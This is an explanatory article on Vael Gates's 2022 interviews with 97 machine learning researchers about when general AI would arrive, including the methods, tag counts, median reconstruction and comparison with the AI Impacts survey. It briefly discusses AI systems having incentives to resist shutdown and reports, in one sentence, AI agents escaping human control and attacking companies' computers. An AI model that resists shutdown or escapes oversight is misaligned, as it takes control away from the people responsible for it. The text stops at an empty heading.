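# What machine learning researchers told Vael Gates in 2022 about when general AI would arrive

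## How the interviews were done and what was asked

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 artificial intelligence researchers about the future of their field. Among other things, Gates asked whether AI general enough to take over any human job would ever exist and, if so, when. People who follow AI call such an estimate a timeline, and it affects how urgent concerns about AI are. In a talk at Stanford that June on early results, Gates (2022) conceded that if such systems were 300 years away, it would probably make sense to wait before getting really worried about them.

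Researchers had already answered similar questions on questionnaires. In a 2016 survey that Gates showed the Stanford audience, 352 authors from two machine learning conferences estimated when there would be an even chance of machines outdoing human workers at every task. Their median answer was about 45 years away. Questionnaires like this record people's estimates but little of the reasoning behind them. Gates's interviews produced long explanations, and the numbers have to be picked out of the conversation.

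Stanford's *Vael Gates*, a short staff biography, lists a 2021 PhD in neuroscience from Berkeley, on computational models of how people collaborate, and some research with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that works on AI safety. *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), in which Stanford's AI institute announced the June talk, gives a broad motive for the interviews, that society does not understand how the people who develop AI see the benefits and risks of their own work. In the talk, Gates described a narrower aim, which was to present researchers with the claims behind the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone and see how they responded.

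The interviews relied mainly on three "core questions." The first asked when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive. The second asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. The third asked whether such systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Starting with the timeline question makes sense, since a person who thinks AGI will never exist has little reason to care what it would do.

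Gates had a stake in the answers, which matters because Gates argued back during the interviews. Gates told the Stanford audience that AGI would likely arrive within their lifetimes and that Gates saw a real possibility of dying early because of it.

### Who took part

The 97 interviews come from two separate sets. Gates held 86 of them between 2 February and 4 March 2022 as a university study, under the ethics review that American universities require for research on people. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) describes the other 11, which were a side project outside the university. All of the 86 and six of the 11 had papers in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. Gates picked the remaining five because their opinions about safety seemed particularly worth hearing. They were generally more senior people at specific organisations and had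 thought about the dangers of advanced AI far more than most. Five people out of 97 can change any overall percentage by only about five points, so the sample is close to one of ordinary conference authors.

The project's page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 conference authors as "randomly selected". The invitations were random, but Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought this tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the money. It is unclear whether sociability would make someone's timeline shorter or longer, or affect it at all.

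Gates took some care to avoid a sample of people who already had strong feelings about AGI, which would have been a more worrying kind of self-selection. The cold email introduced Gates as a Stanford postdoc studying how active researchers perceived AI and the future of the field. It offered payment and gave sample questions about the benefits and risks of AI and about colleagues' attitudes, but did not mention AI safety or risks from advanced AI.

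Most of the 97 people who agreed to be interviewed were young, with a median age of 30 (estimated from the year they finished their first degree). There were 38 PhD students and three full professors. About 68% worked only in academia and 22% only in industry. The United States was the most common place of work, with 57 people, followed distantly by Canada and Britain, and 87 of those interviewed were men. When someone at the June talk asked whether the sample was global, Gates replied that it was biased in the ways one would expect, given who works in the field.

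### How the calls went

Each interview was a Zoom call of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates worked from a list of questions in roughly the same order but spent longer on topics where the conversation became interesting. Gates first asked what area of AI the person worked in, then what excited and worried them most about AI, then what the world would look like at least 50 years in the future, and then the core questions. Questions about policy usually came later, if at all. In some calls, Gates never reached the third core question because the first two took so long.

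The interviews were more like seminar discussions than a poll. Some interviewees said that human biology or creativity had something special that machines could not have. Gates would answer that evolution had made humans, and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. Others wanted to discuss consciousness, and Gates tried to steer them away from it, reasoning that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious.

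Discussing the question gives a person with no settled view time to form one, and it lets the interviewer find out what a vague answer means. But Gates's objections may have influenced estimates given later in the discussion, and the estimates aren't marked to show which ones were affected.

### The timeline question

Gates led up to the question with what they called a "spiel". The wording varied from call to call, but the full version followed the same steps.

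Gates began with a definition, asking people to think of very general systems, "perhaps with the cognitive capabilities to replace all current human jobs", so that one could have a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), the transcript of a call on 24 March with an anonymous computational neuroscientist from the separate set of 11, Gates added that the definition concerned what a system could do, whether or not people chose to hand those jobs over to it.

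This definition is loose because it concerns cognitive ability and leaves unclear whether the machine must also do physical work, such as fixing a roof. A system that could run a company might still be unable to replace every worker, and Gates mentioned only the CEO when summarising the question at Stanford. Gates used "AGI" as a convenient label for all of this and admitted it was imprecise. Two interviewees who answered "30 years" and "80 years" could have been picturing different machines.

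Gates then gave a short history. In 2012 a program called AlexNet, running on graphics chips, did so well at recognising images that much of the field turned to its method, deep learning. In deep learning, people don't write out the rules by hand. They build a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, and adjust the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Ten years later, Gates said, there were systems like GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with "weirdly emergent capabilities". It could generate text and do some translation, coding and mathematics, although OpenAI had not built a separate program for each.

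Gates then extrapolated to a future in which the money kept coming, nations kept competing and young people kept training for the field. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate of the past decade, and hardware improved too, perhaps through optical or quantum computing, one could imagine AI eventually scaling to quite general systems. Scaling usually means improving AI by adding computing power, data and money while keeping broadly the same methods. In the June talk, Gates connected it with the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods able to exploit more computation end up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

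The spiel grouped scaling in this sense with better algorithms and new kinds of hardware, so an interviewee could accept it without believing that bigger versions of GPT-3 would be enough. Gates sometimes asked about scaling on its own afterwards. When the neuroscientist on the 24 March call doubted that current approaches would lead to general AI, Gates asked directly whether simply scaling up deep learning was misguided.

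Gates also raised the possibility that progress would hit a limit and the field would need a paradigm shift, meaning methods fundamentally different from the deep learning of the day. Gates then asked, "do you think this will ever happen, and if so when?" The question was prefaced with "regardless of how we get there", so a researcher convinced that deep learning was a dead end could still name a date.

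Gates asked the question in two parts and did not ask for a probability in either. Someone who replied "50 years" might have meant that AGI was as likely as not by then, or that it was nearly certain. Gates often followed up, but there was no fixed rule for turning a remark into an estimate. The long build-up may also have influenced the replies.

Gates had also just asked interviewees to picture the world at least 50 years ahead. Gates found that most had never thought that far ahead. Many said the question was very difficult, and nothing in a researcher's job rewards thinking about it. The neuroscientist admitted to always having trouble with this sort of speculation. When the timeline question came a few minutes later, the neuroscientist thought general AI was too far off for a good estimate, then settled on "50 plus years", without knowing whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand.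 Because the earlier question had already mentioned 50 years, it is hard to tell how much of that answer was a forecast and how much was repetition of the number.

Gates did not give every interviewee the preamble that mentioned CEO AI and AlexNet. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, a call with a Toronto machine learning researcher on 2 February, Gates asked only "do you have timelines for AGI?" Duvenaud had already brought up AGI when describing the world in 50 years, so the preamble may have seemed unnecessary, but he was still answering a different question from the one the neuroscientist was asked.

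### What had not happened yet

The history Gates told interviewees ended at GPT-3, and the calls were over before several papers on large models came out in April and May 2022. These included PaLM, a very large language model from Google, and Chinchilla, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind that suggested more data could partly replace more computing power. DeepMind's Gato was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. By June, Gates saw these results as further evidence that scaling was working. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's predicted date for a "weakly general" AI, one able to pass a short list of tests, moved earlier during those two months and was 2030 when Gates gave the talk. Some of the 97 interviewees would probably have given shorter timelines if Gates had called them in June.

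Russia invaded Ukraine in late February, during the interviews, and some researchers brought it up. Gates suspected that the invasion made the world feel less stable to them, which would affect their ranking of the dangers facing humanity more than their estimates of when AGI would arrive.

### How the answers became counts

The interviews were free conversations, so similar answers had to be grouped before they could be counted. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of this, going through the transcripts and attaching a short label, or tag, to each passage of interest. For the timeline question, Huang and Gates used tags for "will happen" and "won't happen" and four time-horizon tags (under 50 years, 50 to 200 years, over 200 years, and a wide range). A person who hedged or changed their mind could receive several tags. In 2023 Maheen Shermohammed and Gates released a quantitative analysis, the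 tagging report, in which the estimates are spread across all four horizons.

Shermohammed and Gates call the tagging "somewhat haphazard". They drew up the tags as they went, to capture common themes. Huang did not tag blind, so details about the speaker could have swayed the judgements. Gates, the interviewer, helped and occasionally corrected a tag but did not check them all. This is a weak substitute for the usual safeguard, a second reader who tags the same transcripts independently.

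The reliability of the tags depends on the question. Deciding whether someone found an argument "valid" takes a lot of interpretation, but placing "about 80 years" in the 50-to-200-year bin takes hardly any, so the timeline tags are probably among the more reliable ones. Answers like that of the neuroscientist, who said "50 plus years" but could not choose between a century and a millennium, are harder to tag. One tagger could reasonably put that answer under 50 to 200 years and another under a wide range.

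The other weakness Shermohammed and Gates stress is that Gates did not ask every researcher every question. Gates added some questions partway through the project and skipped others when an interviewee seemed uninterested or likely to be annoyed. This mostly did not affect the timeline question, since 96 of the 97 researchers gave some kind of response to it, but Gates varied its wording, as the Duvenaud call shows.

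Readers can redo most of the tagging themselves because 83 of the 97 transcripts are public. The 11 researchers in the separate set had agreed in advance to let Gates publish their transcripts without their names. Gates at first planned to keep the other 86 private, but wrote to those researchers in July 2022 to ask permission, and 72 gave it. Shermohammed and Gates have invited others to tag the public transcripts more systematically.

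## How the estimates were spread

Most of the 97 researchers expected AGI to arrive eventually. At some point in the call, 73 (75%) said it would happen and 30 said it would not. Nine people said both, so 21 (22%) said only that it would not happen. Three people took neither position.

All nine people who said both also gave a time horizon. Four said over 200 years, three said 50 to 200 and two said under 50. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these nine conversations and found that the estimate came later in the call, which suggests that these people may have changed their minds while talking to Gates. Shermohammed and Gates also had the impression that people who had never thought about AGI timelines were more likely to revise their answers. But some of the nine may not have changed their minds, since a person can say "never" to mean too far off to matter and then settle on 300 years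 when pressed. The nine did choose "over 200 years" more often than the other researchers who gave a horizon (four of nine, against nine of 63).

### Time horizons

Shermohammed and Gates report that, among the people who expected AGI, 32% thought it would take under 50 years, 40% thought 50 to 200 years, 18% thought over 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range. The percentages add up to 118% because someone who gave two answers during the call received two tags.

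Shermohammed and Gates also list how many people had each combination of tags, so the counts can be rebuilt. There were 23 people with a tag for under 50 years, 29 for 50 to 200, 13 for over 200 and 20 for a wide range. These 85 tags belong to 72 people, because eleven people had two horizon tags and one had three (under 50 years, over 200 years and a wide range). The published percentages seem to be based on these 72 people rather than the full 73, since the figure for a wide range is 28% and 20 out of 73 would be 27%. The remaining person expected AGI but gave no horizon.

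These percentages leave out everyone who said only that AGI would never happen, so they make short timelines look more common than they were in the whole sample. The table gives the counts as shares of all 97 people. The last column comes from a version in which Shermohammed and Gates assigned each person a single answer.

| Answer | People who ever gave it | Share of all 97 | People, with one answer each |
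|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 years | 23 | 24% | 19 |
| 50 to 200 years | 29 | 30% | 24 |
| Over 200 years | 13 | 13% | 9 |
| A wide range | 20 | 21% | 20 |
| Will not happen | 30 | 31% | 21 |
| No answer on timing | 4 | 4% | 4 |

At some point in their interviews, 23 of the researchers (24%) said AGI would arrive in under 50 years, or before about 2072. Sixteen of them gave no other answer. The other seven also gave a wide range or a later horizon, or said at some point that AGI would not happen. The five people who joined the sample through informal recommendations could have raised the figure a little. If all five gave a date under 50 years, the share among the other 92, who were ordinary conference authors, would be 20%.

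The most common range, 50 to 200 years, is also very broad. It groups a researcher who expected AGI in 60 years, within the lifetime of many people alive in 2022, with one who expected it in 190.

The audience at the June talk answered the same question in the chat, and their replies differed from the interviewees'. Gates read out about 20 of them, and roughly half gave dates less than 50 years away, including several of ten years or less. Three people thought general AI would not happen. Gates noticed that few people in the chat gave a wide range, whereas a fifth of the interviewees did. People are more likely to give a single number in a chat box than in an hour of discussion, where they have more opportunity to express doubt. The audience had also just heard Gates explain why AI was advancing quickly, and people who attend such a talk may have shorter timelines to begin with.

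### Where the median falls

The tags show roughly where the middle researcher falls, though they don't give an exact median date. Finding the middle researcher requires one answer per person. The last column of the table uses Shermohammed and Gates's rule, which puts anyone who ever gave a wide range under "wide range" and everyone else who gave a horizon under the soonest one they mentioned.

We can order the answers from soonest to latest, leaving out the four people with no answer and putting the 21 who said "never" last. The people who gave a wide range could go almost anywhere in this order, so we can try placing them at each extreme.

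- **Leave them out.** This leaves 73 people, and the middle one is the 37th. The first 19 said under 50 years and the next 24 said 50 to 200, which reaches the 43rd person. The median is therefore 50 to 200 years.
- **Put all 20 at the front.** Now there are 93 people and the middle one is the 47th. The 20 wide-range answers and the 19 under 50 years take up the first 39 places, so the median is still 50 to 200 years.
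- **Put all 20 at the back.** The 47th person now comes just after the 43 who gave horizons of up to 200 years. The median moves to over 200 years.

Placing all 20 at the late end of the range is rather unrealistic, because eight of them had also mentioned a horizon of under 200 years at some point. Moving four of those eight earlier would bring the median back to 50 to 200 years.

The median is at least 50 years in all of these calculations, because even when every wide-range answer is placed among the earliest, only 39 of 93 people fall under 50 years. The median would fall below 50 years only if the wide-range answers were all placed first and everyone who said "never" was also excluded. Excluding them would be a mistake in describing what the whole group expected, since "never" is an answer to the question.

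The nine people who said both that AGI would happen and that it would not are another source of doubt. Under the rule, they count toward the horizon they gave. If they are counted as "never" instead and the wide-range answers are left out, the median stays at 50 to 200 years, but only just, because the middle person is the 37th and that group ends at the 38th.

### Differences between fields

Shermohammed and Gates labelled each person's field in two ways, once from what the person said in the interview and once from their website and Google Scholar profile. The two sets of labels do not match closely. They trusted the labels from websites and profiles more, and those are used here unless stated otherwise. One person could belong to several fields.

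The clearest difference concerns computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images. Vision researchers were less likely to expect AGI (rho = -0.33, n = 94, on a scale from -1 to 1 where zero means no relationship). Ten of the 21 vision researchers (48%) said only that AGI would not happen, compared with 11 of the other 73 people (15%). These counts are worked out from the correlation, which is possible because it compares two yes-or-no facts about each person. The correlation is not statistically significant at the usual threshold when the field labels come from the interviews, so the result depends partly on who counts as a vision researcher.

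People who worked on applications or data analysis tended in the opposite direction (rho = 0.26, n = 94). None of the 18 said only that AGI would never happen.

None of the about 12 researchers in natural language processing were counted as having a timeline under 50 years, even though their field produced GPT-3 and they were the closest to the systems that Gates offered as evidence of progress. A random pick of 12 people from the 93 who gave an answer would include nobody from the under-50 group about 5% of the time, so with a dozen fields to compare, an empty group is not very surprising. Optimization, a group of similar size, also had nobody with a timeline under 50 years.

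The one-answer rule further weakens the result. Four people gave a horizon under 50 years but also gave a wide range, so the rule excluded them from the under-50 group. Some of them could have been language researchers. A safer claim is that no language researcher gave a horizon under 50 years without also giving a wide range.

Deep learning researchers were slightly more likely than average to have short timelines. Of the 25 who answered, 28% were in the under-50-year group, compared with 20% of everyone who answered. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023), Gates adds that all three people already working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had timelines of 50 years or less. Three people cannot show much about a field, and someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to take up that work. Gates called the field analyses "chaotic"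 and warned against trusting them.

### Seniority, institutions and sector

Researchers with shorter timelines tended to have higher h-indices. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that other papers have each cited at least 20 times, so it reflects both influence and time spent publishing. The median among the 87 people with a recorded h-index was 8. Shermohammed and Gates left out one person with an h-index above 200 who did not work mainly in AI. Gates described the relationship as "not strong", and the error bars for the different timelines overlap. Comparing h-indices across fields is also risky because some fields publish and cite more than others.

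People who had started their PhDs longer ago were somewhat more likely to expect AGI at all (rho = 0.24, n = 78), which fits with the h-index result. Age, however, showed no clear relationship with timelines. If experience made researchers expect AGI sooner, older researchers would probably have given earlier dates, but half the sample was 30 or younger and there were few older people to compare.

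Academics at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to expect AGI (rho = -0.27, n = 71). The correlation is negative because higher-ranked universities have lower rank numbers. The ranking covered universities as a whole, not their computer science departments, so it is a crude measure of how close someone was to leading AI research.

The interviews give little support to the view, which Gates notes people usually hold, that industry researchers have short timelines and academics have long ones. The share of academics rose slightly as the horizons got longer, but this pattern did not hold among those who said "never". There were also few industry researchers, with 21 people working only in industry and seven in both sectors.

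Answers also differed by location. Five of the ten people working in Asia said only that AGI would not happen, compared with 19% of the rest. If two of those five had answered differently, much of the gap would have disappeared.

### How much the group differences can bear

Shermohammed and Gates checked roughly 360 correlations between about 30 characteristics and 12 outcomes. Even if none of the characteristics mattered, about 18 correlations would fall below the significance threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. They found 26, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and say it would not be fair to call the results significant.

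The results for expecting AGI look a bit better. Five of the 30 characteristics passed the threshold (computer vision, applications, university rank, years since starting a PhD and working in Asia), where chance alone would produce one or two. Only computer vision would still pass after a strict correction for 30 comparisons, but not after one for all 360. It is the most promising group difference, but someone would need to replicate it in a larger sample with a consistent definition of the field.

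Researchers who expected AGI were also more likely to accept Gates's two arguments about risk: that advanced systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended (rho = 0.28, n = 92), and that they would have an incentive to avoid being shut off (rho = 0.27, n = 89). Most researchers who accepted either argument expected AGI, but many others who expected AGI rejected the arguments.

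## How the researchers reasoned about scaling and its limits

Among the researchers who said AGI would never arrive, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. In the June talk, Gates quoted typical answers such as "I don't think we're progressing fast enough". Others said they would need to see more progress before taking the possibility seriously. Gates was surprised by how many said "never", having assumed that people who work in AI tend to be optimistic about technology.

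Slow progress is a good reason to expect AGI late, but a weak reason to expect it never to come, because a field that keeps moving slowly still advances. The objection also depends on how fast AI was improving in early 2022, and progress has sped up since. The research group METR measures how long tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning take skilled people, then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, GPT-2 (2019) managed tasks that take people a few seconds, GPT-4 managed tasks that take a few minutes, and by September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours. 80,000 Hours isn't neutral, since it urges people to work on risks from AI, but the measurements are METR's. The tasks are closer to a programmer's work than a chief executive's. Even so,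 a researcher who said "never" because of the pace in 2022 no longer has that reason.

### Objections about human minds

Some researchers thought human biology or creativity was special. Others found it strange to imagine something as smart as a human making something smarter than itself. Still others believed AGI would not arrive until scientists fully understood the brain.

Gates usually replied that evolution had made humans and that engineers are often more efficient than evolution. This is a good answer to people who think a designer must be smarter than the thing designed, or must understand the brain first, since evolution has no intelligence or understanding. It is a weaker answer to people who think biology is essential, because evolution worked only with living things. It also doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because evolution took so long that engineers could be more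 efficient and still take 30 years or 3,000.

An interactive guide later reused Gates's replies. Readers choose an objection and then read a counterargument, mostly taken from the interviews. In *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller (2023) admitted to reservations about how rigorous some of the guide's reasoning was.

The creativity objection has become much less convincing since 2022. In October 2026, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many of which had been open for decades. 80,000 Hours also cites a New York Times test from March 2026 in which most people preferred AI writing to passages by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and others. Gates asked what AI could do, and an objection that none of this is real creativity would no longer be about that.

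The claim about the brain has not held up well either, because none of the main causes of progress that 80,000 Hours identifies depends on a new understanding of how brains work.

### The neuroscientist's case for a wall

In *Interview with cvgig*, the computational neuroscientist whom Gates interviewed on 24 March agreed that AI capabilities were growing exponentially but added that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". A saturating function rises and then levels off.

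The standard example is the logistic curve, f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the time of the halfway point. Its growth rate relative to its current size is k(1 − f/L), so at 1% of the ceiling it grows 99% as fast as a true exponential, and at 10% it grows 90% as fast. Nobody could distinguish the two using a few years of noisy data. The difference becomes obvious only near the halfway point, where the relative growth rate has fallen by half.

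This is a good reason not to extend a trend line indefinitely. But the early part of the curve fits a ceiling just above today's systems as well as it fits one a thousand times higher, so the neuroscientist needed other reasons to expect progress to level off soon.

Having seen how much work goes into each small improvement, the neuroscientist thought that any one of the many steps still required could go wrong and put a ceiling on current technology. If AGI needed ten advances in a row and each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten would be about 35%. This calculation assumes that every step is indispensable, but researchers who get stuck often find another route, and overall progress can continue even if each method eventually levels off. That is roughly what happened in 2024, when many people thought that the gains from training ever-larger models were slowing and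 a new way of training them to reason took over.

The neuroscientist's main reason was that researchers don't understand what their networks are doing. Tiny changes to an image that would not fool a human can completely change a network's answer, which suggests that the network isn't detecting what its builders think it detects. The neuroscientist blamed incentives. Companies profit from small gains over their competitors, and most conference papers report that a method beats its rivals without looking into why. This works until the method reaches its limit, when further progress requires understanding it.

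Gates answered that DeepMind and OpenAI had achieved surprising results without much understanding, and that people who got stuck would put more effort into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. The neuroscientist largely agreed, and admitted they might be biased because they didn't want to do that kind of scaling work. But they still thought that in ten years or so the field might be stuck and returning to interpretability.

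That would be around 2032, so the prediction could still come true. The evidence from the first four and a half years is against it, because AI has improved enormously while its builders still understand little of how it works. Sebastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said of one of the new reasoning models that "no tactic was given to the model". The worry about reliability has held up better. The best models can handle tasks of over 16 hours when METR requires success half the time, but only about three hours when it requires success 80% of the time.

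The neuroscientist didn't mention another limit, the growth of computing power. The total computing power available for AI is tripling each year, but 80,000 Hours expects that growth to become unsustainable around 2030, partly because AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity. If AI has not begun to speed up its own development by then, progress could flatten for lack of chips and money, even if the methods still work.

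The neuroscientist also wanted new hardware. An ordinary computer runs a neural network as a program on general-purpose circuits. In neuromorphic computing, the circuit itself is the network, with units that behave a little like neurons and adjust their connections as they run. This could save energy and let a system learn continuously, but such chips cannot run arbitrary programs. The neuroscientist had no idea when the technology would mature, which was partly why the estimate was "50 plus years". AI has since come a long way on more conventional chips, though it still lacks continuous learning.

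### Duvenaud's two stages

David Duvenaud had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI before Gates asked him for his timelines. He expected that in five or ten years expensive AIs would be able to compete with people in some intellectual work, such as law. A company can copy a machine's output, so even one costly expert system would be worth a lot, and white-collar workers would start to lose their economic importance. Some people would push back, but there would be a huge incentive to make the systems cheaper. Five or ten years later, he expected, people would be running enough AI to rival the combined brainpower of the 10,000 most influential humans, and "everything will change really quickly".

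Duvenaud's argument was mostly about economics. He explained why expensive AI would become cheap, but not why he expected the expensive kind in only five or ten years. His attitude to deep learning may partly explain this. He had taken it up reluctantly, finding it "intellectually unsatisfying" but too effective to ignore, and he thought that anyone seriously trying to build AGI should be running massive experiments with a large organisation. He had seen deep learning work despite the lack of understanding that the neuroscientist saw as a barrier.

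Gates summed up Duvenaud's answer as expensive AGI in 10 years and cheaper AGI in 20. Duvenaud agreed, then said this was "the mode of a log normal" and that it would probably take 10 or 20 years longer. He was distinguishing the single most likely date from the later date by which AGI would probably have arrived.

A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This is a natural choice for the length of a project that depends on many factors that multiply together. The length cannot be negative, but the project can overrun by decades, so the distribution has a peak on the left and a long tail on the right. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the peak, or mode, is at e^(μ − σ²), and the median, by which there is an even chance of arrival, is at e^μ. The median is therefore always later than the mode, by a factor of e^(σ²).

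Duvenaud didn't say whether adding the extra years gave his median or his mean, which would be later. If he meant the median, his mode was 20 years and his median was 30 or 40, which requires a σ of about 0.64 or 0.83. The chance of cheap AGI by 2042, the most likely single date, would then be only 26% or 20%, and it would not reach 50% until 2052 or 2062.

His answers also varied within the call. A few minutes earlier, when asked about the world in 50 years or more, he had predicted that there would be at least some AGI more useful than the average worker, though it might still be very expensive and need a huge data centre.

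The first stage has arrived at least as early as Duvenaud expected. He put it between 2027 and 2032, and by 2026 AI was already competing with experts in coding and mathematics. In May 2026 Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said that AI agents were doing in hours or days work that usually took people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months. Costs are also falling, as Duvenaud predicted, and the computing power needed for a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. But his second stage depends on more than price, and AI still cannot do most jobs.

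A comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* notes that Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, was the other researcher who let Gates publish his interview under his own name. Littman had already forecast human-level AI in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, when he was at Rutgers, putting the chance at 10% by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. His forecast is skewed in the same way as Duvenaud's, with 12 years between the first two dates and 50 between the last two.

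Littman's even-odds date is the same as the later of the two dates worked out for Duvenaud, yet the two men sound very different. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman considered AGI likely at some point but very far off. He may have changed his dates since then. A researcher who sounds sceptical and one who sounds alarmed may also sometimes have much the same forecast.

### Bigger models or new methods

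Several researchers told Gates that AGI would need a paradigm shift because deep learning would not produce it. Gates thought the results of April and May 2022 were some evidence against this view. Much more evidence is available now, and it is mixed.

People who expected scaling to bring progress in 2022 were right about the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when more computing power was the largest cause of progress. Developers used most of it for pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. The computing power used to train models has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit about three times as effective each year, which together give a twelvefold annual increase in effective computing power.

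The next big gain is harder to attribute to size. One test consists of science questions that people with PhDs in the subject can mostly answer but outsiders cannot, even with half an hour on Google. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In 2024, OpenAI gave an existing model, GPT-4o, a different kind of training called reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers and writes out its reasoning, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. The resulting model, o1, scored 70%, about as well as the PhDs, without a larger base model.

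But this kind of training depended on pretraining. Before 2023 it didn't seem to work, because models made so many mistakes that they rarely reached a right answer to learn from. Once pretraining had made models good enough, companies scaled up reinforcement learning too, from a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 to more than half by 2026. They also let models think for longer and gave them tools and memory to carry out long tasks.

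So a researcher who said in 2022 that bigger versions of GPT-3 would not be enough was probably right. One who said the field would have to abandon deep learning looks wrong so far, since all of these systems are neural networks and reinforcement learning was already well established. The neuroscientist had praised DeepMind's game-playing systems as examples of reinforcement learning. Gates's version of the scaling story allowed for better algorithms, so it fits what happened better than the claim that size alone would be enough.

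The paradigm-shift objection still has support from Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" Gates used to explain scaling. Sutton thinks large language models are a dead end. As the host reconstructs his argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, these models cannot learn on the job and no amount of scaling will change that, so AGI will need a new architecture that learns continually, as people and animals do. 80,000 Hours also counts the lack of continual learning among the biggest weaknesses of current systems, though larger models that can take in more information at once might partly make up for it.

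Reinforcement learning works best where someone can quickly check the answer, which matters a great deal for AGI as Gates defined it. A chief executive's decisions may take years to prove right or wrong, and they depend on knowledge of a particular company that no training set contains. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and coding and still be poor at running a company. Progress on messier tasks has also been quick, but from a lower starting point.

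### Bodies and learning from the world

Several researchers thought AGI would need a body, and might even have to be a robot that grew up in surroundings like a human child's. The neuroscientist expected to see "embodied agents" first, meaning systems that perceive and learn at the same time. Littman had said in the Q&A that intelligence comes from experimenting with the world and seeing what works.

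The simplest version of this view is that a machine cannot learn about physical objects from text. In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* gives a better version of the embodiment objection, which is that general intelligence requires an agent to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Some defenders of machine intelligence reply to the embodiment objection that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. The article calls this a poor response because it doesn't address the need for feedback. The alien presumably became intelligent by living somewhere.

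A physical body may not be necessary if feedback is what matters. AI agents now learn by acting in virtual environments, and Anthropic's Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game using only the images on the screen. It took 50 hours, which is around human level. But a game gives much clearer feedback than a workplace or a kitchen. Perception also remains a bottleneck for agents, and robotics lags behind.

The embodiment objection is therefore still largely untested. A system that could do every cognitive job without a body would refute it, and it would gain strong support if systems without bodies stalled while robots that learned from experience moved ahead, but neither has happened.

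### Whether people would stop

Some researchers thought AGI would never arrive because people would see the danger and stop. Gates doubted this and asked how good humans are at stopping something with "huge amounts of money and power and people behind it". Duvenaud was even more pessimistic and thought that by the time people realised AI was out of control, shutting it down would do so much economic damage that they couldn't go through with it.

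This "never" differs from the others because a person can believe it while thinking AGI is technically easy. For it to come true, people would have to recognise the danger in time, agree on what to do and enforce the agreement against anyone who wanted to continue. Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026. AI agents had escaped human control and attacked real companies' computers, but investment continued to grow, and the leading AI companies were earning more than $100 billion a year. Governments could still slow the work down, and 80,000 Hours treats regulation as one of the main reasons AGI might take longer than the trends suggest.

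## How the answers compare with the 2022 AI Impacts survey

A few months after the interviews, AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how AI may develop, asked researchers from the same two conferences a similar question in a written survey. It randomly divided researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 between its own survey and one run by other researchers, and contacted about 4,271 people. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 of them replied between 12 June and 3 August, a response rate of 17%.

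Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey collectively gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059, 37 years later. Only about a quarter of Gates's interviewees ever gave an estimate under 50 years, and the median estimate was between 50 and 200 years.

### What the survey measured

AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which ruled out, for example, a war that shut down research.

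AI Impacts worded its question about when HLMI would arrive in two ways. Some people gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Others gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gave three points on a curve showing how likely they thought HLMI was by any given date.

To combine the answers, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. It then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to HLMI within t years, the average for N people is

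F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the headline forecast is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%. In 2022 this was 36.6 years. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the date from 2059 to 2060.

### Tasks and jobs

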